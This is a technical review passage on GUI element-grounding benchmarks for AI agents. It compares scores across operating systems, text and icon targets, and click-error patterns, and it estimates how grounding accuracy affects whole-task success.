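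| Windows | 74.67 | 75.08 | 70.11 | 69.05 | 66.64 | 43.91 |
| macOS | 78.72 | 77.44 | 75.65 | 72.51 | 67.59 | 58.84 |
| Linux | 79.16 | 76.19 | 59.16 | 69.91 | 65.80 | 53.93 |
| iOS | 83.57 | 70.37 | 93.63 | 70.82 | 60.23 | 77.39 |
| Android | 80.10 | 75.73 | 92.70 | 63.09 | 58.78 | 79.49 |
| Web | 81.18 | 78.11 | 90.65 | 69.46 | 65.34 | 74.84 |

InternVL3-72B answered questions about as well on Linux as on iOS, scoring 4 points lower on the easy questions and 6 points higher on the hard ones, but it scored 34 points lower on basic grounding. Qwen-Max-VL also answered questions about as well on Linux as on iOS, but scored 23 points lower on grounding.

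The difference in scale between the two kinds of score can't explain this pattern. A correct answer earns at most 0.833, so InternVL3-72B's content score of 79.16 means that it answered at least 95% of the Linux questions correctly, yet it missed 41% of the targets. The number of options per question may also vary by platform. A platform with six options for every question would score 11% higher than one with four for equally good answers. That could explain several points of the gap between Linux and iOS, but not all 34.

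Qwen2.5-VL-72B's results look similar. It scored 6 points higher on Linux than on iOS for the easy questions and 16 points lower for basic grounding. Its grounding scores are less trustworthy, though, because Shi and colleagues measured an overall score of 69.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version, about twice the 33.85 that Wang and colleagues reported. The higher figure also casts doubt on the earlier comparison with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ByteDance trained from the 7-billion-parameter model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 64.32, but its apparent 30-point gain from training on interfaces may mostly reflect how Wang and colleagues ran the original model.

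These results suggest that models have more trouble locating elements on Linux screens than understanding what the screens contain. However, Claude wrote the content questions and could choose what to ask. It had to write an easy question about every screenshot, even a crowded one, and could base it on a large heading or an open menu. Element grounding leaves less room for such choices because many controls in a dense toolbar are small. Similar content scores across platforms therefore show that models understand the main content of Linux screens, but not that they can make out every small control. InternVL3-72B also scored so high on the easy questions that its results left little room for differences between platforms.

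### The platforms differ in more than their operating systems

In the supplement to their paper, Wang and colleagues list the software behind each platform's screenshots. The Linux screenshots come from 11 programs:

- GIMP
- three LibreOffice programs
- the code editor VS Code
- Zotero
- Thunderbird
- OneNote
- Slack
- Chrome and Firefox

Most of these are for work and put many small controls on the screen. The Android screenshots come from 20 apps, mostly for video, music, shopping, reading and social media. Phone apps need buttons large enough for a finger and have less space for them. So even if the operating system had no effect, Android would probably still score higher than Linux.

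At least 11 of the Android apps on the list are Chinese services, such as Douyin and Zhihu, and presumably show mostly Chinese text. The instructions are in English, so a model often has to match an English description to a Chinese label. Android is still one of the two easiest platforms, although this mismatch ought to make it harder. Either language matters little for these models, many of which were trained by Chinese companies, or the larger targets more than make up for it.

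Some of the iOS and web items come from ScreenSpot-V2, on which good models now score above 95%. Wang and colleagues say that only a small share of the screenshots comes from public datasets, so removing those would probably change the scores only slightly. The screenshots also range from single windows to full screens, and the mix may vary by platform. An icon takes up more of the image when the screenshot shows only one window.

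These differences also limit what the error margins can show. The 6.5-point margin on the Linux score accounts for chance in which items the researchers drew from these 11 programs, but not for the choice of programs. For conclusions about Linux in general, the sample is 11 programs, and replacing GIMP with a music player might move the score by more than 6.5 points.

ScreenSpot-V2 provides a useful check, because it also has mobile, desktop and web items and reports text and icons separately. Zhao and colleagues list these scores:

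| Model | Desktop, text / icon | Mobile, text / icon | Web, text / icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 90.7 / 63.6 | 95.2 / 75.8 | 90.6 / 77.3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 99.0 / 92.1 | 99.3 / 89.1 | 97.9 / 91.1 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 100.0 / 94.3 | 99.0 / 91.0 | 95.3 / 92.6 |

OS-Atlas-7B, from 2024, found icons much harder to locate on desktops than on phones. The two newer models do at least as well with desktop icons as with mobile ones, though differences of two or three points mean little because each figure is based on only about 200 items on average. POINTS-GUI-G-8B shows no weakness on desktops here, but in MMBench-GUI it scores about 10 points lower on macOS and 11 points lower on Linux than on phones, even with basic instructions. So a screen isn't hard just because it comes from a desktop. ScreenSpot's many cropped screenshots and fairly large targets probably explain the difference.

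### Text, icons and kinds of software

ScreenSpot-Pro sorts its targets by the kind of software and by whether they are text or icons. The table below gives scores from Xu and colleagues, with the text score first. The CAD (computer-aided design) category includes AutoCAD, and the last row covers screens of the operating systems themselves.

| Software | UI-TARS-72B | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B with zoom |
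|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 18.8 / 12.5 | 80.2 / 48.4 | 89.3 / 65.6 |
| Creative | 57.1 / 15.4 | 78.8 / 44.1 | 82.8 / 67.1 |
| Development | 63.0 / 17.3 | 88.3 / 64.1 | 92.2 / 73.1 |
| Scientific | 64.6 / 20.9 | 90.3 / 54.5 | 91.7 / 57.3 |
| Office | 63.3 / 26.4 | 91.5 / 56.6 | 93.2 / 75.5 |
| Operating systems | 42.1 / 15.7 | 86.9 / 44.9 | 86.0 / 57.3 |

For GUI-Owl-1.5-32B without zoom, accuracy depends more on whether the target is text or an icon than on the kind of software. Its text scores differ by at most 13 points between software categories, but within each category it scores 24 to 42 points lower on icons than on text. The older UI-TARS-72B also had trouble with particular software, locating 63% of text targets in development tools but only 19% in CAD programs. The office and CAD icon scores have margins of error of 12 or 13 points because, judging from the published percentages,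 the test included only 53 office icons and 64 CAD icons.

If icons are this much harder, a platform's score depends heavily on how many of its targets are icons. Let *s* be the share of icons, *T* the accuracy on text and *I* the accuracy on icons. The platform's overall accuracy is then

*A* = (1 − *s*) × *T* + *s* × *I*

The ScreenSpot-Pro results contain a real example. The percentages imply 177 text targets and 53 icons for office software, and 154 text targets and 145 icons for development tools. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's overall accuracy is therefore:

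- office: 0.77 × 91.5 + 0.23 × 56.6 ≈ 83.5%
- development: 0.515 × 88.3 + 0.485 × 64.1 ≈ 76.6%

Models score 7 points lower on development tools than on office software, and nearly all of that gap comes from the mix of text and icon targets. With the same share of icons, development tools would score about 82.7%, less than a point from office software. Differences between operating systems in MMBench-GUI could arise in the same way. Anyone with the models' answers could test this by using the benchmark's labels to score text and icon targets separately on each platform.

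However, not all the Linux programs belong to the harder categories. Three of the 11 are LibreOffice programs, and office software is one of the easier categories in ScreenSpot-Pro. The Windows screenshots also include Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The low Linux scores must then come from the other programs, from LibreOffice being harder than Microsoft's programs, or from models having seen less of this software in training.

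### Enlarging the same screen

Comparing different screens cannot fully separate these causes, because any two screens differ in many ways. A more informative test keeps the screen and the instruction the same and changes only how the screen is shown to the model, which is roughly what zooming does. In the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, the enlarged crop is half the screenshot's width and half its height, so the target becomes twice as wide and twice as high.

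For GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, zooming raised accuracy on icons by 3 to 23 points, depending on the software. Accuracy on text changed much less, from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4, except in CAD programs, where it rose by 9. MAI-UI-32B gained 7 to 17 points on icons. Its text scores rose by 9 points in CAD programs and by 5 in creative software, and otherwise changed by about 2 points or less. The gains on icons suggest that models miss them partly because they are small, and not only because the models don't know what the pictures mean.

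The version of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B that reasons before it answers is an even clearer case. On full screenshots, it located 46.7% of the text targets in CAD programs and 83.1% in development tools. With zoom, it located 83.8% and 88.3%, which narrowed the gap from 36.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Most of this model's extra difficulty with CAD programs therefore came from how their screens appeared at full size, rather than from the subject matter.

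Since zooming also removes clutter, these experiments can't isolate the effect of size. Even with zoom, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scores 16 to 34 points lower on icons than on text within each category. This is probably because icons are harder to recognize as well as smaller, or because zooming still doesn't enlarge them enough.

Image resolution can also affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues at first trained their model on images of up to 2000 by 2000 pixels but set no limit when they tested it, and it did poorly on the larger screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro. They raised its score by more than 10 points by shrinking large test images to the size used in training and by training on larger images.

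Both remedies helped, even though the first, shrinking the screenshot, makes the targets smaller. The model must have gained more from seeing images of a familiar size than it lost in detail. A model with this problem would do worse on any operating system whose screenshots came from larger displays. Researchers could check for this using the screenshot sizes in MMBench-GUI's files.

### Training removes much of the Linux gap

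If something about Linux itself made its elements hard to locate, a general improvement in a model should leave the gap in place. MAI-UI-32B is a good test, because its developers started from Qwen3-VL, and the *MAI-UI Technical Report* gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter version of that model as well:

| Platform | Qwen3-VL-32B | MAI-UI-32B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 93.4 / 71.3 | 93.0 / 78.7 | −0.4 / 7.4 |
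| macOS | 92.8 / 74.3 | 92.8 / 87.6 | 0.0 / 13.3 |
| Linux | 78.0 / 56.1 | 86.9 / 77.6 | 8.9 / 21.5 |
| iOS | 95.5 / 88.8 | 97.1 / 92.4 | 1.6 / 3.6 |
| Android | 97.2 / 88.5 | 98.0 / 93.2 | 0.8 / 4.7 |
| Web | 92.6 / 78.6 | 96.1 / 92.5 | 3.5 / 13.9 |

Training improved accuracy most on Linux with both kinds of instruction. With advanced instructions, it raised the model's hits on Linux from 110 to 152 out of 196, which removed about half of the misses, compared with only about a quarter on Windows. Linux had the most room to improve, but that can't fully explain this difference.

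The developers collected part of their training data by letting a model explore operating systems running in containers, which isolate software on a server. Containers usually run Linux, so the training data may have included many Linux screens.

Other models' scores fit this explanation. GTA1 scores between 70 and 72 on basic Linux instructions at all three sizes. OpenCUA-7B, which has a different training history, scores 81.7, even though its overall score is 6.5 points lower than GTA1-72B's. On Android, OpenCUA-7B does slightly worse than GTA1-72B. ScaleCUA-32B, trained on data from several platforms, scores 81.2 on Linux.

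So the low Linux scores of 2025 were partly due to a weakness in particular models that better data could reduce. This still doesn't separate the effect of the operating system from that of its programs, because a model trained on Linux screens sees both. It may have learned what Linux windows look like in general, or only where the buttons are in GIMP and LibreOffice.

### Whole tasks rank the platforms differently

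The table gives Wang and colleagues' success rates for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on its own and with GPT-4o as its planner, on MMBench-GUI's single-application tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The last column gives Xu and colleagues' 2026 results for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B on the benchmarks that most of those tasks came from, so the tasks are not exactly the same. The web figure in that column is for the version of the model that reasons before acting.

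| Platform and original test | Tasks in MMBench-GUI | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, WindowsAgentArena | 145 | 15.9% | 26.2% | 44.8% |
| macOS, new tasks | 35 | 11.4% | 8.6% | no result |
| Linux, OSWorld | 268 | 29.8% | 22.9% | 56.5% |
| Android, AndroidWorld | 116 | 31.6% | 42.2% | 69.8% |
| Web, WebArena | 155 | 14.2% | 25.8% | 48.4% |

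Accuracy on whole tasks is also highest on Android, but the ranking of Windows and Linux reverses. With basic instructions, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B locates 15 percentage points more of the targets on Windows than on Linux, but it completes 12 points fewer of the tasks. The web is nearly as easy as phones for element grounding, but much harder for whole tasks.

Each platform's tasks come from a different test, with its own authors, applications and criteria for choosing tasks, so comparing Linux with Windows also means comparing OSWorld with WindowsAgentArena. Results also depend on the agent. Switching the planner to GPT-4o raised success by 10 points on Windows and lowered it by 7 on Linux, although the model that located the elements stayed the same. Linux's 14-point lead became a 3-point lead for Windows. A fixed property of the screens therefore can't explain why one platform is harder than the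 other in these results.

The macOS results cover only 35 tasks, too few to conclude much from. A score of 8.57% is three completed tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 11.43% on its own is four. Three successes out of 35 are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 22%. Claude 3.7 also completed four tasks, so macOS is its best platform in these results, ahead of Android, but one or two fewer successes would change that.

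At level 4, where tasks span several applications, some of the differences come from the software around the model. Four of the eight agents have no web results because that software gives them no action for switching browser tabs. Android has 30 tasks at this level and macOS has 35, so one task changes accuracy on either by about 3 percentage points.

Model size also affects success more on some platforms than on others. Moving from the 2-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 to the 32-billion-parameter version raises success by 19 points on Windows and 13 on Linux, but only 2 on Android. The order of the platforms stays the same, but the gap between Android and Windows shrinks from 42 points to 25. The size of that gap therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular pair of tests.

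### What a clean comparison would need

To find out whether the operating system matters, researchers would have to run the same applications on several systems. Firefox, VS Code, GIMP, LibreOffice and Zotero all run on Windows, macOS and Linux. The document, language, window size and display scaling should be the same on every system, and annotators would mark the same buttons and reuse the same instructions. Any remaining difference in accuracy would then come from what the system itself adds, such as fonts, window borders and the position of the menu bar. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, such as enlarging the icons or switching the interface to Chinese.

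Such a test wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose a model hits 10% of the targets only on Windows and 5% only on Linux. A test with about 470 matched targets would have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point difference. If the targets were different on each system and the model scored 90% on one and 85% on the other, the test would need about 680 targets per system, more than three times as many as MMBench-GUI has for basic instructions on Linux.

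A rough version of this comparison is possible with existing data. MMBench-GUI includes Zotero on Linux and macOS, OneNote on Linux and Windows, and YouTube on Windows, Android and iOS, and each item's file records its platform and application. But the 191 basic Linux instructions average about 17 per program, and a score of 70% on 17 items has a margin of error of 22 points. Researchers would need to pool results across all the shared programs and many models to draw a conclusion. They also couldn't treat YouTube on a phone and on a desktop as the same screen, because its designers rearranged the layout to fit the phone.

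## Do wrong clicks land on the wrong element or just beside the right one?

Where wrong clicks land is evidence of whether a model points badly or misinterprets the instruction. If it identifies the right element but points badly, its wrong clicks should fall just outside that element, whereas if it misinterprets the instruction, they should land squarely on some other element.

This evidence is less direct than it sounds, because on a crowded screen even a small slip hits a neighboring element. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another but grabbed the row above, moving "Admin" instead. The model had apparently chosen the right role and misjudged its position by one row, but judged only by the element it hit, the click looks like a wrong choice. Conversely, a model that mistakes one toolbar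 button for the next will click a few pixels from the target, which looks like poor aim.

### What lies under the wrong clicks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCLICK*, collected 161,640 clicks from ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The items came from five datasets, including ScreenSpot-Pro, MMBench-GUI and OSWorld-G. The researchers used a detection program, OmniParser-v2, to mark the elements on every screenshot. For each miss, they recorded whether the click hit another element or the background, and whether it was "near" the target, meaning inside a rectangle with the same center as the target but three times its width and height.

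Depending on the dataset, 74 to 88% of the misses landed on another element, whereas random clicks would have done so only 23 to 39% of the time. For every model on every dataset, the largest group of misses landed on other elements outside the near zone.

That seems to favor wrong choices over poor aim, but neither comparison rules out slips. Controls sit close together, so a click that slips off a button is much more likely to hit another control than a click at a random place on the screen is. A miss counted as "far" can also land close to the target. The near zone around the Zotero checkbox ends 24 pixels above and below it, so a click on the next line of the dialog could count as far. In the earlier example of a 24-pixel icon, each image patch covered 42 pixels of the screen. The near zone reaches only 36 pixels from the icon's center, so an error of one patch would be a far miss.

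Zhang and colleagues also compared how densely misses fall inside and outside the near zone:

R = (*e* / *a*) / ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *a*))

Here *e* is the share of misses inside the zone and *a* is the share of the screen that the zone covers. If the zone covered 1% of the screen and held 20% of the misses, R would be about 25. If misses were spread evenly over the screen, R would be 1, but it was at least 2.7 for every model, dataset and zone size tested. R slightly underestimates the clustering, because *a* includes the target itself, where no miss can fall. So misses cluster around the target, even though most of them land elsewhere.

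Different models often click the same wrong element, which is the best evidence that they choose wrongly rather than slip. Among items that at least two models missed, 55 to 79% had a wrong element that two or more models clicked. Random slips would scatter over several neighboring elements. Several of the ten models were trained from Qwen models and may share their weaknesses, but this would still be a tendency to choose the wrong element.

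Bad labels explain few of the clicks on wrong elements. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 of these clicks and judged that only the annotated target fitted the instruction in 94% of cases. The review doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong element or aimed at the right one and missed, since both errors can put the click on a wrong element.

### What training and zooming remove

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to tell targets from the elements that models confuse with them. They found 4,292 examples in which two other models had both clicked the same wrong element, and added as many ordinary ones. Besides the usual training on coordinates, the model received a penalty when its attention didn't favor the right element clearly enough:

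penalty = log(1 + exp(0.3 + S_wrong − S_right))

S measures how strongly the model's attention connects the instruction to an element. The penalty is about 0.85 when the two elements have the same score and falls to about 0.17 when the right one leads by 2. A related term ranks the right element against several others at once.

The table gives results on ScreenSpot-Pro as percentages of all items. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it also includes any answers the scoring program couldn't use.

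| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Hit the target | Hit another element | Background or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7 | 33.8 | 11.5 |
| Trained on random examples | 59.9 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Trained on the selected examples | 62.4 | 32.3 | 5.3 |
| With the penalties as well | 66.0 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| With a second look at enlarged crops | 72.4 | 25.9 | 1.8 |

Training raised accuracy by 11.3 points, but more than two thirds of that came from fewer clicks on empty background (the last column). Clicks on other elements fell by only 3.5 points, although the method was designed to prevent them. The original model answered in pixels and the trained ones on the 0 to 1000 scale, so part of the first gain may come from the format. Because clicks on empty background fell faster, wrong elements rose from 75% of the original model's misses to 94% of the final version's.

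The second look lets the model examine enlarged parts of the screenshot and compare its answers. It reduced wrong-element clicks by 4.4 points, more than all the training had. The instruction stayed the same, so better interpretation can't have been the main reason. Many of these clicks probably happened because the model couldn't see small elements clearly enough to tell them apart, or couldn't locate them precisely. A click on the wrong element is therefore weak evidence that a model misinterpreted its instruction.

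### Choosing between two candidates

*GUI-Primitives* tests the choice more directly. Its 994 items form pairs that share a screenshot and a reference element, such as a debugger icon. One instruction asks for the icon to the right of it and the other for the icon to the left, so the correct answer switches between two candidates. The researchers tested 19 models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, and recorded whether each click hit the target, the other candidate or neither:

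| Relation | Clicks that hit neither candidate | Correct choices among clicks that hit one |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 83.2% | 0.90 |
| Above or below | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| Nearest or farthest | 92.4% | 0.89 |
| First or second in a list | 60.3% | 0.82 |
| Same row or column | 92.5% | 0.73 |
| Visible or hidden | 88.1% | 0.55 |
| Inside or outside a panel | 91.9% | 0.55 |

For the first four relations, a model that hit either candidate usually hit the right one. Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the two candidates on 62 of 185 carefully checked items, and 60 of those clicks were correct. For the last two relations, the choices were no better than chance. All of those items use computer-drawn screens, and the 142 items about panels reuse only four reference elements, so the result may not hold for real software. The figure for rows and columns drops to 0.53 under a looser rule, and the researchers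 don't interpret it.

*GUI-Primitives* counts a click on any third element as "neither", so the large number in that column isn't necessarily evidence of poor aim and doesn't contradict the finding that most misses hit other elements. The paper's list of errors includes many clicks on or close to the reference element, which made up 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's on the relations it examined. A model that clicks the debugger icon when told to click the icon beside it may have ignored half of the instruction or missed its target by one icon. If any answers were still in the wrong coordinate frame, they would also be counted as "neither".

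To separate near misses from distant ones, the researchers also accepted any click within twice the target's diagonal of its center. On the computer-drawn screens, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 36% to 76%, which they take as a sign that most errors there were slight imprecision. The rule is too generous to support that conclusion. A typical target there covers 1.3% of the image. If that target were square on a 1920 by 1080 screen, the rule would accept clicks up to 464 pixels from its center, an area as large as a third of the screen. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answers with the top left corner on almost half of the items, yet it still scores 62% under this rule.

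The looser score is more informative on real screenshots, where targets are much smaller. The same calculation allows an error of about 90 pixels there, yet the models listed score only 3 to 23%, so most of their misses on real software were more than slight.

In another experiment, the researchers marked the two candidates with numbers and had models name one. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, so it could usually choose correctly once it no longer had to find the candidates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 22% to 57% and OS-Atlas-Base-7B from 10% to 52%, but both ended close to the 50% expected from guessing between two marks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 40%, which is worse than guessing and hard to reconcile with its 60 correct choices out of 62. Perhaps the program misread some of its answers.

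### Look-alikes and elements that don't exist

Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, distinguish confusing the target with a similar element from inventing a position for an element that isn't there. Their test, GUI-HalluBench, has 1,000 items on English interfaces and 1,000 on Chinese ones. In about 40%, the target has a look-alike on the screen, such as a table tennis icon when the instruction asks for tennis. In the other 60%, the requested element doesn't exist and the model should refuse. These are some of the English results:

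| Model | Located a target with a look-alike | Refused an absent target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Jedi-7B | 63.3% | 43.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8% | 41.1% |
| UGround-7B | 55.7% | 38.0% |

The first column counts every wrong answer the same, whether the model chose the look-alike or missed both elements, so it doesn't measure how many errors came from choosing the look-alike.

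The second column is easier to interpret because, as in ROSE, poor aim can't explain a click when there is no target. The general-purpose models refused about two thirds of the impossible instructions, while most specialist models refused fewer than half, much as in VenusBench-GD. GUI-Owl-7B is an exception, so training on interfaces doesn't have to cause this problem. Further training that included 10,000 interfaces with such traps raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 67.8% to 74.3%.

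### Targets a few pixels wide

Sacco and colleagues divided PointerBench into three suites of 500 items each, all on screens of 1024 by 768 pixels. The spreadsheet suite includes ordinary cells as well as column borders 1 to 3 pixels wide. The text suite covers words, single characters and cursor positions in six languages, and the professional suite covers controls from 100 applications. A program drew the screens, so the exact position of every letter is known.

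The table compares three general-purpose models with two specialist ones:

| Target | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GTA1-32B | UI-Venus-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 97.6% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Professional software | 82.4% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| Text, all items | 69.6% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 29.6% | 25.8% |
| Words | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 70.5% | 52.7% |
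| Characters | 70.4% | 51.9% | 48.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Cursor positions | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% | 22.5% | 25.7% |

Claude Fable 5 hits nine words in ten but only about two thirds of the cursor positions. It scores 70.4% on characters, but that test has just 27 items, so the margin of error is about 17 points. The cursor result is more reliable, with 187 items and a margin of 7 points. The leading models reliably place the cursor at the start of a line, but none reaches 50% on positions directly before, after or between words.

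This looks like a failure of precision, since a model that can find a word can presumably also find where it begins. The point scores can't confirm this because they don't show how far the misses were from the target. But Sacco and colleagues did sort the errors on the 134 text items that require a box. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed a combined 218 times, and only 10 of those boxes were in the wrong region. Nearly all the others cut off part of the text, included too much, or both.

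These errors can be tiny. A box passes if it covers at least 90% of the correct area and at least 70% of the box lies inside that area. For a word 100 pixels wide and 20 high, a box that extends 3 pixels beyond the word on every side passes, but one that extends 4 pixels fails.

Errors follow a different pattern on professional software, where icons are 38% of the items but 57.3% of the four best models' failures. Those models missed 28% of the icons and 9% of the text targets. Target size alone probably doesn't explain this, because the typical target in the professional suite covers 4.5 times the area of the typical target in the text suite. A model that can hit most words should be able to hit an icon once it has identified the right one. Sacco and colleagues conclude that models have trouble connecting an intended action to the right icon. That is plausible, but they didn't record what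 the wrong clicks hit. They have released every model's answers, so others could check this.

### When the click has to produce a state

For some controls, the click must land on a particular spot within the element. Any click on a volume slider hits the right element, but only one spot sets the volume to 60%.

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,209 items on desktop, web and mobile screenshots. For each, a model first located the control and then gave the point that would produce the requested state. UGround-7B, the best of eight models, located 53.0% of the controls but hit the right part only 22.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash located 36.4% and hit the right part 10.0% of the time. The gap between locating the control and hitting the right part was largest for sliders and seek bars, and much smaller for steppers, which change a value one step at a time.

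The two scores come from different instructions, so the second may be lower partly because its instruction is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues also report that models usually reach the exact state once they hit the right part. This tells us little, because the items are static images on which no clicks were executed, and the scores for hitting the part and reaching the state are identical for nearly every model.

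The experiment with hints is more useful. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the right part for 17.6% of the mobile items. The model then produced its own hints in a separate step. A written description of the target, including its appearance and its position relative to other elements, raised accuracy only to 17.9%, while a rough box around the target raised it to 26.1%. The web and desktop results followed the same pattern. If misinterpretation had been the main problem, the description should have helped more. So the model could often work out roughly where to act, but not when it had to give the final point directly.

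*ComponentBench* tests agents on working web pages instead of still images. It has 30 tasks for each of 97 kinds of control, and a program checks the final state after at most 20 steps. Agents did worst on controls that people operate in one or two movements. Averaged over six models and four ways of presenting the page, they succeeded on 24.4% of the tasks with resizable columns, 38.3% with window splitters and 39.9% with sliders that set a range. The figure was 91.6% for buttons, links and other simple navigation.

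Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failures of five models by cause:

- In 20.2%, the agent found the right slider or meter but couldn't set the value.
- In 19.9%, it lost a temporary state, such as an open menu.
- In 11.6%, it didn't confirm its change.
- In 11.2%, it acted on the wrong element or the wrong copy of a control.

GPT-5.4 mini, for example, had to drag a meter to 42%. The bar was about 100 pixels long, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent grabbed the correct bar immediately but had reached only about 28% when it ran out of steps.

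These shares are rough. The program that assigned the causes started from the kind of control, so it treated a failure on a slider as a problem with setting the value unless the record showed otherwise. When a language model labeled the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead, it attributed 31.6% to a wrong element or copy, but its list had no category for setting a value. Most of the runs also let agents choose elements by number, which makes failures from poor aim less likely.

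Moderate clutter on the page lowered success by 14.3 points when agents had only screenshots and had to give coordinates, but by only 0.2 points when they also received the accessibility tree and chose elements by number. The tasks were the same, so clutter seems to make elements harder to locate by sight but hardly affects whether agents understand what to do. This helps to explain the wrong-element clicks.

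### General-purpose and specialist models

The leading general-purpose models now locate elements better than the specialists in every PointerBench suite. Their lead is smallest for ordinary controls in professional software and largest for characters and cursor positions. Specialists led in 2025, and some other general-purpose models still score near zero because of the coordinate frame.

Much of the difference is probably due to the overall strength of the leading models, but training on interfaces still helps among models of the same size. GTA1-32B averages 54.9% on PointerBench, compared with 50.7% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-32B. The gain comes from spreadsheets and text, with almost none on professional software.

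On spreadsheets, specialists also make errors that have little to do with aim. UI-Venus-2-9B hits at least 89% of cells and headers when the instruction names them, but only 3% when it has to count rows or columns from another cell. The cells are the same size in both cases, so the model must be choosing the wrong one. Claude Fable 5 gets 98.3% of these relative instructions right. UI-Venus-2-9B scores between 32% and 56% on column borders and resize handles, where poor aim is the more likely cause.

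The most common error depends on the target and the model. When small open models miss an ordinary control, they mostly click another element, often because they can't see small elements clearly. Many specialist models also click when the requested element doesn't exist. The leading general-purpose models make few errors on labeled controls, and when they miss an icon, they have probably chosen the wrong element. Their misses on text usually land a few pixels from the right place. With sliders, splitters and column borders, both kinds of model often find the control but fail to hit or drag to the exact position.

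## Does better element location still raise task success?

Better element location greatly raised task success for agents that missed almost every target. The effect is smaller and harder to measure for agents that already hit most of their targets. It depends on how many clicks a task needs and what the agent does after a miss.

### From single clicks to whole tasks

Suppose a task needs ten clicks, each click has the same chance of hitting its target, and one miss makes the task fail. Raising click accuracy from 93% to 98% would then raise the task success rate from 48% (0.93¹⁰) to 82% (0.98¹⁰).

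Most misses aren't fatal, though. An agent usually takes a new screenshot after each action, so it can see that a menu didn't open and click again. Let *p* be the chance that a click hits and *r* the chance that the agent notices a miss and can try again. The chance that it eventually gets the click right is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.8, accuracy of 93% becomes 98.5% per step, and 98% becomes 99.6%. Success on the ten-click task is then 86% and 96% respectively, so the same five-point gain in accuracy raises success by only 10 points.

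The formula assumes that a second try is as likely to hit as the first, which is optimistic. An agent that can't make out an icon will probably miss it again, and some misses do damage that a second click can't undo. But agents can also try a different method. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to start a video stream in the media player VLC. It clicked beside the Play button and wrongly assumed it had finished. A version with examples of past recoveries used a keyboard shortcut to reopen the dialog and completed the task.

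Each step also requires the right decision. If the agent decides correctly with probability *q*, a step without recovery succeeds with probability *p* × *q*, and raising either probability from 0.93 to 0.98 has the same effect. In practice, the larger gain comes from whichever has more room to improve.

Long tasks leave more chances for error. The best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 11.53% of the very long, repetitive tasks in *OS-Marathon* (2026), while people completed 82.62%. Small clicking errors could add up to such a gap, but the paper also attributes it to poor planning, inconsistent repetition and forgotten closing steps, and doesn't separate their effects.

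### When a person locates the elements

Having a person locate the elements is the most direct way to measure how much location affects task success. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this with their web agent, SeeAct, in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. GPT-4V received a screenshot and described the next action in words. In the automatic version, a small model then ranked the elements in the page's HTML, and GPT-4V chose from the top 50 in groups of 17. In the assisted version, a person read GPT-4V's description and picked the element it referred to.

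The results for the same 90 tasks, on recorded pages and on live websites, were:

| Element location | Recorded pages, no wrong step allowed | Recorded pages, one wrong step allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| By a person | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

On live websites, having a person locate every element raised the number of completed tasks from 34 to 46. That removed about a fifth of the automatic version's 56 failures, but 44 tasks still failed.

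The 13-point gain is also uncertain, since the margin of error is about 14 points if the two sets of runs are independent. The single-step results are more certain. On recorded pages, the automatic version got 33 to 42% of steps right and the assisted version got 62 to 65%, with a gap of at least 20 points in each of three task groups.

The live results also show that multiplying per-step success rates can badly underestimate task success. The tasks took about seven actions on average, and seven steps at 63% each would give a success rate of about 4%, but the assisted agent completed 51.1% of tasks. One reason is that scoring on recorded pages counts only the original annotator's route as correct, while on a live website the agent can take another. GPT-4V also corrected some of its own errors, such as a phone number in the wrong format.

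Zheng and colleagues found that the gap between the two versions was wider on longer tasks, as one would expect if location errors carry over into later steps. But only 18 of the 90 tasks needed ten or more actions. The automatic version chose from a list of HTML elements, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in coordinates. The person may also have understood some vague descriptions that no grounder could have followed.

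### Swapping the planner and the grounder

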